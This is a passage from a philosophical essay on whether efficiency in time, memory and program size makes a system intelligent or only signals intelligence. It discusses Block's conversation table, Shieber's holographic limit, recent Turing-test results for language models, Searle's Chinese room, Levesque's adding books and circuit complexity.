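Block imagined a region where matter is infinitely divisible, so that the whole table might fit inside a human head. Shieber answers with the holographic principle, a result from research on quantum gravity that limits the information in a region by its surface area, however finely its matter divides. Under that limit, a table filling the universe could cover only 24.5 seconds of conversation, or about 18 if signals need time to cross the table. Block could correctly reply that he needs only a conceivable table, and that physics could have been different. That would preserve his point about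 the definition of intelligence, but it would give a judge in this universe no reason to suspect a table.

### The actual world, and compression

Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot defended Turing along similar lines in 2009. In a passage quoted by McDermott, they argue that Block's example matters only if Turing meant to define thinking, since a definition must hold in every possible world, including worlds with enough room to store the table. They find no evidence in Turing's writings that he claimed anything stronger than that a machine thinks if it does well in the imitation game in the actual world. McDermott agrees that Turing was not defining anything, but says he does not see what difference the possible worlds make.

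Limits on storage matter because an imaginary table can refute a definition but not a claim about real machines. This weaker claim might still be true only by luck, perhaps because nobody has yet bothered to build a machine that cheats successfully. It would then give judges no reason to trust the next machine. Shieber's calculation removes this worry for full tables. If his figures are right, it is physically impossible to build one for any test in which the judge says more than about a hundred words.

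Dowe and Hajek (1997), in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, proposed adding the restriction to the test itself. McDermott summarises their requirement as a demand that the program be of reasonable size, so that it compresses what it knows about the world. Compressing information means storing it in fewer symbols, usually by finding a pattern. A list of the even numbers up to a million takes about three million digits, but a rule for producing them takes one line. The rule also gives the next even number, which the list does not contain, and this is why compression is connected with learning. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) discuss that connection in a paper about a program that takes IQ tests.

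Dowe and Hajek called a later version of their proposal "non-behavioural" because the examiner has to measure the program as well as talk to it. Shieber tries to reach the same conclusion without inspecting the machine. Block could accept Dowe and Hajek's requirement without changing his position, as he had already argued that a judge needs to know something about how a machine works.

But a very small program can also pass without being intelligent. Shieber gives a six-line example that takes two Turing Tests at once and sends each judge's messages to the other. Each judge is talking to an intelligent person but credits the machine, just as Block's chess player gets credit for the grandmasters' moves. The program needs almost no time or memory, so limiting storage doesn't rule it out. The judge must also know that nobody outside is helping the machine.

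### The tests that language models have passed

In 2025, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested language models with a version of Turing's game. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the results together with a longer replication. In each round of the 2025 test, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The players were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers recruited online, who took turns as judge and as human witness. They produced 1,023 usable games.

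Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with two sets of instructions. The minimal set told the model to convince the judge that it was human, and gave some background about the game and recent news. The other set also gave it the persona of a young, rather introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist from the 1960s, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model given the minimal instructions. In the replication, every game lasted a full 15 minutes, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The table gives the percentage of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

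| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Online workers, 5 minutes | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

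When the three newer models used the persona, judges did no better than chance at telling any of them from a person, and they chose GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than the real person. They still recognised ELIZA most of the time, so they were not just guessing.

*Who are you?* (2026) describes an earlier game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model, and were right in 60 per cent of the games against a model. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a three-party test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2 and no time limit. They expected the model to fail because its training text contains much less Finnish than English. Of 36 judges, 17 ended up right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. This result is consistent with guessing, but with so few games it is also consistent with judges being right about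 two-thirds of the time.

These tests rule out a full conversation table, but their length in minutes is a poor measure of how decisively they do so. Shieber's judge talks without a pause, whereas a typical conversation in the five-minute games had only eight messages, about four of them from the judge. If the judge's messages averaged ten words, they carried about 200 bits, well short of the 610 needed to exceed the capacity of a table that fills the universe. The Finnish games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but the judges asked only about five questions each. Tests of this kind do not quite reach Shieber's cosmic limit.

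The models run on ordinary hardware, which can't store a lookup table large enough for even a short conversation. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. At 16 bits each, they take up about 6.5 trillion bits. By Shieber's formula, a lookup table of that size would run out after 43 bits, or fewer than nine words from the judge. Even one filling the mile-radius sphere in the last row of the earlier table would run out after 19 words. A judge who sent four messages of five words each would exceed both limits.

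The results do not show how much intelligence a pass requires. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it can do far more, and the persona instructions raised GPT-4.5's overall success rate from 36 to 73 per cent without making the model any more capable. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of the games. They were more often right when they chose a witness as the human because the witness did not know something. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test may measure how human a machine seems, which would have been easier to confuse with intelligence in 1950.

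They also consider whether the models won through superficial tricks such as slang. They think this can't be the whole explanation, because a machine that passes has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes against. The Finnish results weaken that argument. Segersven and Henttonen found 23 assessments in which the judge took colloquial language as a sign of a human author, and only 2 of these were correct. Where judges share a false belief about what machines can't do, a machine can beat real people by exploiting it.

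### Partial tables and tricks

A machine could cheat without storing every conversation. Block suggested a hybrid that combines a modest number of trees with some tricks for saving storage. It could use a restricted vocabulary, or imitate an Aunt Bertha who gets confused or chatters on whatever the judge says. Block conceded that such tricks only postpone the exponential growth. If they postpone it long enough, however, Shieber's argument rules out the full table but not a hybrid that someone might actually build.

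Shieber's numbers limit what the stored part of a hybrid could contribute. If the store holds ten trillion replies, it covers roughly one in 10¹⁷ of the about 10³⁰ conversations possible after the judge has said 20 words. If the judge chooses her remarks at random from that range, the hybrid's tricks have to handle almost every conversation.

Real judges' questions are far from random. In 61 per cent of Jones and Bergen's games they made small talk, and a modest stock of replies about jobs and weekends would cover much of it. This weakens the analogy with interactive proof, where the verifier's challenges have to be unpredictable. Shieber recognises the danger of a "cooked demo", where the questioner keeps to topics the machine can handle. An impressive transcript of such a demo proves nothing to a reader who doesn't know how the questions were chosen. A good judge can ask questions for which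 no programmer would have prepared a reply. Jones and Bergen's judges were most accurate when they typed something strange or used a known trick for making a model abandon its instructions, but few of them did.

McDermott thinks Block's hybrid is appealing because people misunderstand chatbots. They see a trivial program get through a short conversation and assume that a program ten times longer would last ten times as long, although the number of possible conversations multiplies with every exchange. He describes how entrants in the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing Test competition with lenient rules, invented zany characters, asked the judges about themselves, and printed long prepared speeches to use up the time. In 2013 he found these programs "ridiculously easy to expose". ELIZA, which relies on such tricks, fooled about a quarter of judges in five-minute conversations and a sixth in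 fifteen-minute ones, which supports his view.

He also asks what "tricks" means, since "one man's tricks are another man's trade". If it means any programming technique that saves storage, every program that can converse is a table plus tricks, including one that reasons about what the judge has said. Calling a program a hybrid is then no reason to deny that it is intelligent. If "tricks" means keyword matching and evasion, the charge of fraud is a real one, but whether such a program can pass is an empirical question, and so far none has come close. Block's suggestion does not describe a program that does well under hard questioning and is still obviously stupid.

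McDermott was too confident in one respect. In 2013 he wrote that if we know anything, we know that a chatbot can't pass the Turing Test. By chatbots he meant programs built from scripts, but language models have since passed using neither scripts nor the explicit modelling of knowledge he thought necessary. Whether they are hybrids in Block's sense depends on how much of their conversation comes from memory.

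### How much language models memorise

Language models do memorise text. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had stored a few well-known books, including *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, almost entirely, though it had not stored most of the books they tested. If a judge asked such a model to continue a famous passage, a perfect answer would be little evidence of its intelligence.

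The parameters don't have enough room for this to be the general method. Meta trained LLaMa-3.1-405B on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, or very roughly 60 trillion characters. At Shieber's one bit per character, that text would take about 60 trillion bits even after ideal compression, nine times what the parameters can hold. The real capacity is probably smaller. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, LLaMa-3.1-405B could hold between 2 and 3 per cent of its training text.

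Morris and colleagues also trained hundreds of small models on datasets of different sizes. With little data, a model stored individual texts. Once the data exceeded its capacity, it retained less about each text and became better at predicting text it had never seen. Dowe and Hajek's requirement should favour this behaviour, since a model that cannot store its examples has to find patterns in them. The results are also direct evidence that limited storage leads to generalising, which Shieber infers only by elimination.

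A system that finds patterns in text can still lack much of what a person knows. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing Test among rock climbers, in which a language model was fluent in the sport's slang and facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Generalising from climbers' writing was not enough for it to pass as a climber. The evidence of generalising is much stronger in mathematics. The AI systems that proved long-standing conjectures in autumn 2026 could not have copied those proofs from their training text, because nobody had found them yet.

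## Whether efficiency makes a system intelligent or only indicates that it is

A tight limit on storage is good evidence that a machine isn't reading its replies from a table. Some writers go further and claim that working within such limits is part of what understanding or intelligence is. They developed this view mainly in reply to the philosopher John Searle, who argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, however good the replies.

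### Searle's room and the crude rule book

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules that identify symbols only by their shape. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back when people outside pass him others. He and the people who write the rules eventually become so good at this that his answers match a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer following the same rules would have nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it would not understand Chinese either.

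Some AI researchers replied that the man is only part of a system that includes the rules and the paper he works on, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered by having the man memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The man then contains the entire system but still has no idea what any of the symbols mean.

Many critics think Searle's Chinese room story persuades people only because they picture a crude rule book. The philosopher Daniel Dennett complained in 1991 that Searle gets readers to imagine too simple a case. He argued that a program able to hold such a conversation would have many layers and a vast knowledge of the world. The forum post *Against John Searle, Gary Marcus, the Chinese Room thought experiment* argues that the program in the original story is effectively a lookup table, and that a room that used an internal model of how things in the world relate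 to each other would understand Chinese.

Searle based his Chinese room on programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale, which answered questions about short stories, rather than on a lookup table. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether he ate it, such a program would answer no, although the story never says so, because it stores a representation of what usually happens in restaurants. Searle says he could have "any formal program you like" and still understand nothing. He means his argument to cover compact, well-organised programs as well as tables, so critics can't refute it merely by pointing out that the table is impossible. Doing so can only make his conclusion seem less obvious, by reminding people how little they know about what running a realistic program would involve.

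The computer scientist Ian Parberry objected that Searle imagines a world in which computation takes no resources. He proposed that understanding is a method for carrying out cognitive computations with limited resources. On this view, a system can have knowledge without understanding, and the conversation table seems an obvious example. The proposal makes efficiency part of what understanding is, but it is about understanding rather than intelligence. Parberry also thought that a symbol-processing program for human cognition might exist in principle but need too many resources for anyone to design or run it, and he did not use his proposal to defend the AI of his day.

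### A room that adds numbers

It is hard to say what a rule book for Chinese would have to contain, so it is also hard to say what someone who memorised it would learn. The computer scientist Hector Levesque therefore replaces Chinese with arithmetic in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). A person who can't add sits in a room, receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and follows a book of instructions for producing the sum.

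Levesque's Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on down to twenty levels. The person uses the first number to choose a chapter, the second to choose a section, and after the twentieth finds the sum printed on the page. Levesque takes it as uncontroversial that this person is not adding. But the book needs 10²⁰⁰ entries, and he puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰. (The usual estimate is nearer 10⁸⁰, which makes the book even less possible.)

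Book B is no bigger than a pamphlet. It contains a 100-entry table of the sums of any two single digits, and instructions for working through the list column by column and carrying digits to the left. A full list takes 600 look-ups in the table. Levesque claims that anyone who memorises Book B learns to add, even someone who has never heard of addition.

Levesque argues that the size of Book A's table is not the reason it fails. He describes another book with a table of 10,000 entries, which handles two columns at a time. Yet another book uses a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. The device needs 10²⁰ entries, about the limit of what anyone could build in 2009, and the person uses it to add up the list one number at a time. Levesque counts both methods as addition. The first works in base 100 and the second in base ten billion, as schoolchildren work in base ten.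 But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the person could look up the answer on the same device in one step, and Levesque would not call that knowing how to add.

He thinks the difference is general competence. With about one more page, Book B would work for lists of any size and numbers of any length, whereas Book A has no procedure to extend. He admits that even calling Book B's reader an adder is a "courtesy", since the book as written covers only lists of twenty ten-digit numbers.

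So Levesque appeals to resources to rule out Book A, not to explain why Book B is addition. Once nobody can look up the whole answer, he sees no plausible way to produce it except by taking the numbers apart and combining smaller sums. That reasoning supports the evidential claim. He then argues that if nobody can fake adding even twenty numbers, it is absurd to suppose that someone could fake an unrestricted conversation in Chinese.

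Searle could accept everything Levesque says about addition. Levesque points out that Book B could use unfamiliar marks instead of digits, and then its reader would add without knowing that the marks stood for numbers. Searle makes the same complaint about the Chinese symbols. He also says that his adding machine understands nothing, although it adds perfectly well. Levesque has a good argument that a small enough rule book would give its reader a real ability. But to show that the reader understands Chinese, he also needs the premise that anyone who can converse in Chinese must know what the words refer to, and Searle designed his story to cast doubt on that premise.

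### Whether a thinker has to be fast

Even with a compact program, a man working by hand would take an absurdly long time to reply. *Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990) discusses this complaint and reports Searle's answer that a slow thinker is still a real thinker. Dennett disagreed, arguing in his 1987 essay "Fast Thinking" that speed is essential to intelligence because a creature has to work out what is happening around it in time to respond.

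The Churchlands compare Searle to an imaginary critic of James Clerk Maxwell, the physicist who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic moves a magnet up and down in a dark room, sees nothing, and concludes that moving magnetic forces could never amount to light. The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but their frequency is about 10¹⁵ times too low to see. The Churchlands argue that people may likewise see no understanding in Searle's room, but that this doesn't prove symbol manipulation can't produce it. The low-frequency waves are the same kind of thing as visible light, so if the analogy holds, a slow room could have understanding that nobody notices. The comparison therefore doesn't make speed part of what understanding is.

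In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) contrasts programs with electromagnetic radiation, which has physical effects of its own. A program is a pattern of symbols that can run on any suitable material, even beer cans, and he thinks the pattern has no causal powers in itself. If he is right, running the program faster would only produce the same symbols sooner. A defender of machine understanding can reply that a running program is always a physical process, and that Searle hasn't shown which physical powers a mind needs.

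The Churchlands agree with Searle that his Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, but their reason is that brains process signals along millions of pathways at once, and programs that work step by step had performed badly at tasks such as recognising objects. Searle responds by imagining a gymnasium full of English speakers who each play the part of a brain cell, none of whom understands Chinese. By the Churchlands' count, a fair version would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than 10,000 times the Earth's population. They say that if someone did assemble it, it would be natural to assume that this large, slow, oddly made brain could think.

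According to Šekrst and Skansi, the logician Alasdair Urquhart accuses both sides of ignoring efficiency, and so of failing to distinguish machines that exist only as mathematical objects from machines someone could build. The charge fits the Churchlands' opening argument, where they say that a computer with enough memory and time can display any systematic pattern of responses. Copeland objects that some systematic patterns are not computable. The Churchlands' claim is true of a time-limited conversation, but a lookup table is enough to make it true.

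Urquhart's charge has less force against Searle's answer about parallel machines. Searle says that a machine that takes one step at a time can compute anything a parallel machine can. This remains true when resources count, because a single processor can imitate a thousand by doing the work of each in turn, which takes roughly a thousand times as long. If a polynomial number of processors can finish a task in polynomial time, one processor can also finish it in polynomial time. So anyone who thinks that the parallel system understands, but that its step-by-step imitation doesn't, needs a reason other than polynomial growth.

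### The constitutive argument, premise by premise

Aaronson describes a reply to Searle that combines several of these points. On this view, Searle encourages people to picture something like the giant table, which would indeed lack understanding but could never exist. A compact and efficient program that passed the Turing Test would be another matter. To explain how it could be so small, we would have to suppose that it represented abstract concepts and was able to learn and reason. Aaronson points out that, if this is right, the difference between polynomial and exponential growth helps decide which systems have minds. For intelligence, the argument runs as follows:

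1. The conversation table is not intelligent.
2. A compact program with exactly the same behaviour is intelligent.
3. The table and the compact program differ in the resources they use.
4. Therefore the difference in resources is what makes one intelligent and the other not.

Aaronson finds the reply "extremely interesting" and admits that it flatters his pride as a complexity theorist, but he doesn't take a position on it. He describes the reply as being about what is "sentient", and adds "conscious, intelligent, self-aware" in brackets as if these properties went together. They may not, so an argument of this form could succeed for intelligence and fail for consciousness.

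McDermott rejects the first premise, that the lookup table is not intelligent, because the table might encode an intelligent program. People who accept the premise often do so for Block's reason, that the machine only echoes its programmers. That reason applies equally to a tiny table, so it competes with inefficiency as an explanation of why the large table is not intelligent.

The second premise presupposes that the compact program exists. Most tables have no short equivalent, for the same reason that most long strings of random digits have no short description. A table of Aunt Bertha's replies probably does have one, if a computer can simulate her brain. The argument has a larger problem when critics use it against Searle. He claims that no program is sufficient for understanding, so a critic who replaces "is intelligent" with "understands" in the second premise assumes that Searle is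 wrong.

The third premise is true, but the step from it to the conclusion is the weakest part of the argument. The table and the compact program differ in many ways besides resource use. The table repeats replies that people wrote in advance, while the program works them out. The program can probably also carry on after the hour is up, and it can use a fact it learned early in the conversation without storing a separate copy of everything that might follow. To find out whether resources make the difference, we would have to change only the resources.

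Suppose that before giving its nth reply, the compact program counts to 2ⁿ. On a machine that counts a billion numbers per second, this delays the twentieth reply by a thousandth of a second and the sixtieth by 36 years. The program's running time now grows exponentially, but it forms each reply exactly as before. If it was intelligent without the counting, it is hard to believe that the counting makes it unintelligent.

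The example suggests that a program's inner organisation makes it intelligent, and that compactness is a sign of that organisation. Aaronson reasons similarly in his version of the reply to Searle. He treats concepts, learning and reasoning, which we would expect to find in a mind, as the best explanation of the program's small size. The same reasoning supports the evidential claim, which doesn't need the conclusion in step 4.

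Someone who agrees with Parberry could defend a weaker constitutive claim, that an intelligent system must contain an efficient method but need not be efficient overall. If understanding is a way of saving resources, the counting program still has it, because the program contains an efficient method even though it also wastes time. The table contains no such method. Defenders of this claim still have to say which efficient methods count, since a program that compresses photographs also saves resources by exploiting patterns, and no one thinks it understands the photographs.

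### Time, memory and program size

The third premise also leaves open which resource it refers to. The table below compares four systems. In the table, n is the length of the conversation or, for the truth-table test, the number of variables in the formula. Memory is the working space a system uses while it runs, and program size includes any stored replies.

| System | Time | Memory | Program size |
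|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation table | proportional to n | very small | exponential |
| Short program that first builds the whole table for itself | exponential | exponential | small |
| Truth-table test for formulas of logic | exponential | about n | small |
| Compact conversation program | polynomial | polynomial | small |

A limit on time alone doesn't exclude the conversation table, which answers almost at once. If the table were written on a Turing machine's tape, the machine might have to travel a very long way to reach the right entry. But when the table is part of the instructions, each symbol the judge types just moves the machine to its next internal state. Šekrst and Skansi call this "just routing", because the programmers put all the real computation into the program beforehand. Book A is also quicker than Book B, needing 20 steps instead of 600.

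A time limit also restricts memory, because a machine can't use more squares of tape than it has time to visit. Šekrst and Skansi compare such a machine to the owner of a huge factory who has only an hour and can't reach every workstation. But a time limit doesn't exclude the conversation table, because the machine reads a single branch and never needs to visit the rest. Excluding the table requires a separate limit on program size.

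Šekrst and Skansi also suggest that people would more readily call a machine intelligent if it answered quickly using a vast amount of memory than if it answered slowly using little. They may be right about how people react, but the conversation table is the extreme case of a fast answer from vast storage, so this reaction is a poor guide to intelligence for anyone who thinks the table is unintelligent.

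Restricting a machine's memory and program size does not ensure that it will finish in a practical amount of time. Urquhart, in the chapter *Complexity* (2004), notes that the truth-table test needs only enough tape to work through one row at a time, but it may have to go through 2ⁿ rows for a formula with n variables.

### A separate program for each length

Complexity theorists normally require one program to handle inputs of every length. No single conversation table does this, but there is one table for an hour's conversation, a larger one for two hours, and so on. Theorists call computation non-uniform when each input length may have its own program.

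If we allow a different program for each input length, and the programs can be any size, a time limit excludes no function. For each length, a program can store all the answers in a table and look one up in about as many steps as the input has symbols. Such tables exist even for the halting problem, although no single program could produce all of them.

To make the idea useful, theorists limit the size of the programs, which they usually describe as circuits. A circuit is a network of simple parts called gates. An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Each circuit accepts inputs of one fixed length. Signals pass through it once, without looping back, so the number of gates limits both its size and the work it does. A problem has polynomial-size circuits if the number of gates needed for inputs of length n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Every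 problem that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time has such circuits.

Most functions do not have small circuits. For inputs of just 20 bits, a table of yes-or-no answers has about a million entries, so there are roughly 2 to the power of a million ways to fill it in, and far fewer small circuits. Claude Shannon used this kind of count in 1949 to show that most functions of n bits need roughly 2ⁿ/n gates, only a modest saving over the table. If sensible conversation has small circuits, it must have regularities that most functions lack, and the circuits must use them. This gives some mathematical support to the idea that compactness indicates inner structure.

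Unlike a limit on time, a limit on circuit size excludes the conversation table. But it doesn't guarantee a general method, because the circuit for one input length may have nothing in common with the circuit for the next. Some problems that no Turing machine can solve have tiny circuits. For example, if the right answer depends only on the input's length, each circuit needs to store only one bit, even if no algorithm could compute that bit for every length.

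Such a series can lack general competence in Levesque's sense. Book A belongs to a series in which every longer list needs an entirely new book, whereas the extended Book B is a single method for all lists. His reason for calling only Book B addition is closer to uniformity, the demand for a single program, than to a limit on time or size.

### A sorter, a chess player and a slow mind

A standard program for putting names in alphabetical order splits the list in two, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the results. With 20 names it needs at most 69 comparisons, and no method that works by comparing pairs of names can guarantee fewer than 62. The program is short, almost as fast as possible, and works for lists of any length. Nobody thinks it is intelligent, so efficiency and a general method are not enough to make a system intelligent. Someone who holds the constitutive claim can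 answer that efficiency is only one part of intelligence, which also requires a wide range of abilities.

A very inefficient sorter makes it less clear that efficiency is part of what makes a system intelligent. Suppose a program tries every order of the 20 names until it finds one that is alphabetical. There are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so testing all of them at a billion per second would take 77 years. This program also works for any list, and it seems right to say that it is sorting, though in a stupid way. Perhaps using fewer steps makes one system more intelligent than another that does the same task, but doesn't determine whether a system has any intelligence at all.

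A program could play perfect chess by exhaustive search, following every possible line of play to the end and working backwards to find the moves that guarantee the best result. The program would be short and need little memory, because it could discard each line before starting the next. But Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games. Even at 10¹⁸ games per second, the search would take around 3 × 10⁹⁴ years.

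Unlike the conversation table, this player meets limits on memory and program size and fails only a limit on time. Block's complaint about borrowed intelligence doesn't apply, since no programmer thought of its moves. Some people will still hesitate to call it intelligent because it has no general ideas about chess, such as why a weak king position is dangerous. That objection is again about how the player works, and its enormous running time may be only a symptom of that.

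Aaronson's discussion of knowledge gives a better reason to think that time itself matters. He notes that someone can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win, even though the rules determine the answer. He suggests that knowing a language or a game often means having a method for answering questions about it, and that perhaps we should add "in a reasonable amount of time". If so, the exhaustive player has a method for finding the best opening move but doesn't yet know what that move is. Efficiency would then be part of what knowledge is, but it doesn't follow that it is part of what intelligence is, and Aaronson doesn't say so.

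Judging the chess player by how its running time grows requires larger boards, because ordinary chess has a single board size and a finite number of positions. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play on an n-by-n board takes exponential time by any method. A polynomial time limit would therefore exclude a perfect player with deep strategic insight as well as the exhaustive player, because the task is hard regardless of how they play.

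Programmers have calculated perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, and a compressed table of the results takes up less than 20 terabytes. A program can play these endings better than any grandmaster by looking up each move in the table. Realistic limits on storage can therefore rule out a table for conversation but not for a narrower task. This is a reason to trust the evidential claim, that efficiency indicates intelligence, only where the range of possible situations is very large.

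For the third case, suppose that a computer simulates a human brain accurately but a million times slower. A reply that would take the person two seconds takes 23 days, and an hour's conversation takes 114 years. Multiplying all running times by a million doesn't change how they grow with the size of the task. If the original process takes n² steps for a task of size n, the simulation takes a million times n², which is still polynomial. Judged by that growth alone, the slow mind is as intelligent as the person.

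The same is true of Searle's room if he simulates a brain by hand. Suppose that each of the 10¹⁴ connections the Churchlands count carries one signal per second, and that he can process one signal per second. Each second of brain activity then takes him about three million years. This slowdown is also a fixed multiple, so anyone who grants intelligence to a compact program on a fast computer can't use a polynomial-growth standard to deny it to the room. That standard would reject the program that counts to 2ⁿ before each reply, even though counting delays its twentieth reply by only about a millisecond.

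Dennett's argument concerns actual speed, so it does count against the slow mind, which could not dodge a car or maintain a friendship. But that mind is slow only relative to its surroundings. If a computer simulated both the brain and a street a million times slower than real time, the simulated person would cross the road as safely as anyone else.

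## Computing an answer and solving a problem

Šekrst and Skansi hold that the conversation table computes its replies but doesn't solve the problem of having a conversation. They think philosophers of mind should ask what a system can solve rather than what it can compute. They call their paper a chapter, but it seems never to have appeared in a book. Šekrst's publication list on PhilPeople includes it without a book or journal, and PhilArchive labels it a manuscript.

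### The restated thesis

Šekrst and Skansi quote the Church-Turing thesis as "Anything computable is computable by a Turing machine". They object that this wording leaves out minds, because in their view the mind doesn't compute. Minds and computers both solve problems, so Šekrst and Skansi restate the thesis as "Anything solvable is solvable by a Turing machine", which they say includes the old version.

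They consider the objection that people solve some problems without any procedure, as when someone consoles a sad friend just by doing "her magic". They reply that success by accident doesn't count as solving a problem. A lottery win may end a person's money troubles, but nobody thinks buying tickets is an alternative to managing money responsibly. They add that the original thesis faces the same objection. A program that takes two single-digit numbers and prints a random number from 0 to 18 will sometimes print the correct sum, but they say it isn't computing addition, because it has no procedure for adding.

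This reply deals with the lottery and the random adder but not with the friend. The adder is right one time in 19, whatever the two numbers are. A person who is good at consoling people succeeds much more often than she would by luck, even if she can't say how. For the restated thesis to cover her, Šekrst and Skansi would have to show that her brain follows a procedure that a Turing machine could carry out, which a critic would dispute.

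Lookup tables are their main example of computing without solving. A child who multiplies 771 by 81 remembers the single-digit products and works out the rest. If she had memorised every product of three-digit numbers, they say, she "would not need to solve the problem at all". They say the same of the conversation table and of Searle's Chinese room, which they treat as a table. They compare this to a spouse's death, which ends a couple's marital problems but isn't the right solution to them. In their view, a program solves a problem only if it is "elegant, efficient, and self-sufficient", and running in polynomial time is not enough.

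### What "solve" means

Šekrst and Skansi never define solving, and their comparisons don't show what is wrong with using a table. The lottery and the random adder fail because nobody can rely on them, but a multiplication table gives the right product every time. The spouse's death removes the problem without answering any question, whereas the table gives a correct answer.

Their three adjectives don't settle the matter either. A table is efficient in time, and elegance is a matter of taste. "Self-sufficient" is more promising, because the table depends on someone else having worked out its entries. Block made the same complaint about his machine. But the child also learned from someone else that 7 times 8 is 56, and Šekrst and Skansi don't object to her using it.

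They are also inconsistent about slow methods. They write that "a brute-force solution is still a solution", though not a good one. Elsewhere they say that an inefficient program computes without really solving, and they dismiss an answer to the conference housing problem that takes a couple of millennia. Perhaps they think that solving is a matter of degree. But as it stands, their use of "solve" expresses their verdict about the table without giving an independent reason for it.

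The paper also changes how it relates solving to computing. When it restates the thesis, it calls solving "more general than computing", so solving should include all computing. But when it discusses tables, it says a system can compute without solving, so solving requires something extra. If solving is the narrower notion, the restated thesis can't include the original one.

It is also unclear whether the restated thesis is still about machines and rote procedures. If solving a problem means reaching the right answer by following exact instructions, the new thesis just repeats the Church-Turing thesis. If solving includes everything people do, such as consoling a friend, the thesis says that machines can match every human ability. Turing's analysis of a person calculating on paper doesn't support that claim, though it may be true. If solving has to be efficient, the thesis comes close to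 the Extended Church-Turing thesis, which is a separate hypothesis about physics.

### Time, memory and consciousness

Šekrst and Skansi give speed more weight than memory in judging intelligence, and stress that a machine can reuse memory but not time. This fits badly with their claim that the conversation table doesn't solve anything, since the table should do very well if speed counts most.

Two technical slips make this conflict harder to see. The first is the claim that a lookup takes constant time, meaning that the time doesn't depend on the input's length. A machine has to read the numbers before it can look anything up, and longer numbers take longer to read. The second is using constant time to distinguish looking up an answer from working it out. If no number may have more than three digits, both the lookup and the school method take bounded time.

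They also treat the table as a use of memory, and conclude that "time is subsumed by space". But the table is extravagant in program size, which they leave out when they compare time and memory.

A third slip affects their view of which problems matter for AI. They think a fast method for an NP-complete problem would matter more than one for an NP-hard problem, because the NP-complete method would carry over to other problems. But a problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and the NP-complete problems are the NP-hard ones that are themselves in NP. A fast method for any NP-hard problem, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, would therefore also carry over to all of NP.

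Šekrst and Skansi end their paper by concluding that fast and efficient computation isn't sufficient for consciousness, since an ordinary computer multiplies ten-digit numbers easily without being conscious. Almost everyone would agree. Šekrst and Skansi add that efficiency seems to be necessary "for selected problems", but they don't say which ones. They may mean that a system that needed exponential resources to hold a conversation would not be conscious.

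To link consciousness to efficiency, Šekrst and Skansi appeal to how people would react. They imagine a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves like a person but has no experiences, and suggest that we would hardly think it sentient if it took ages to reply. But people could wrongly judge a very slow conscious being the same way, such as an accurate brain simulation running at a millionth of normal speed. Šekrst and Skansi also warn that slowness doesn't show a lack of consciousness, because one person can give the recipe for carbonara at once and another has to think about it. That difference is a few seconds and has nothing to do with exponential growth. Their evidence supports a modest claim about when people attribute consciousness, but it doesn't show that consciousness requires efficiency.

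### Knowledge as a method for a family of questions

Aaronson notes that formal theories of knowledge usually contain rules such as "if you know P and you know Q, then you know P and Q". If such rules apply without limit, a person who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. Anyone who knew the rules of arithmetic would then know Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the problem of logical omniscience.

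Treating a person's knowledge as just a list of the true sentences she knows would avoid the problem, but Aaronson rejects this because a list doesn't explain how or why she knows them. He prefers to start from an example by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can soon confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, since (40 + 3)(40 − 3) is 1600 − 9, but they may be stuck if asked for the prime factors of 1591. The two answers have the same content, so it is hard to say whether these people know the factors.

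Aaronson thinks the puzzle comes from treating each question in isolation. In his view, knowing the answer means knowing how to answer questions of that kind, and the two questions belong to different families, multiplication and factoring. The school method multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n² steps. For the fastest factoring method he cites, the number of steps grows roughly like 2 to the power of the cube root of n. Someone can therefore know a fast method for multiplying without having one for factoring.

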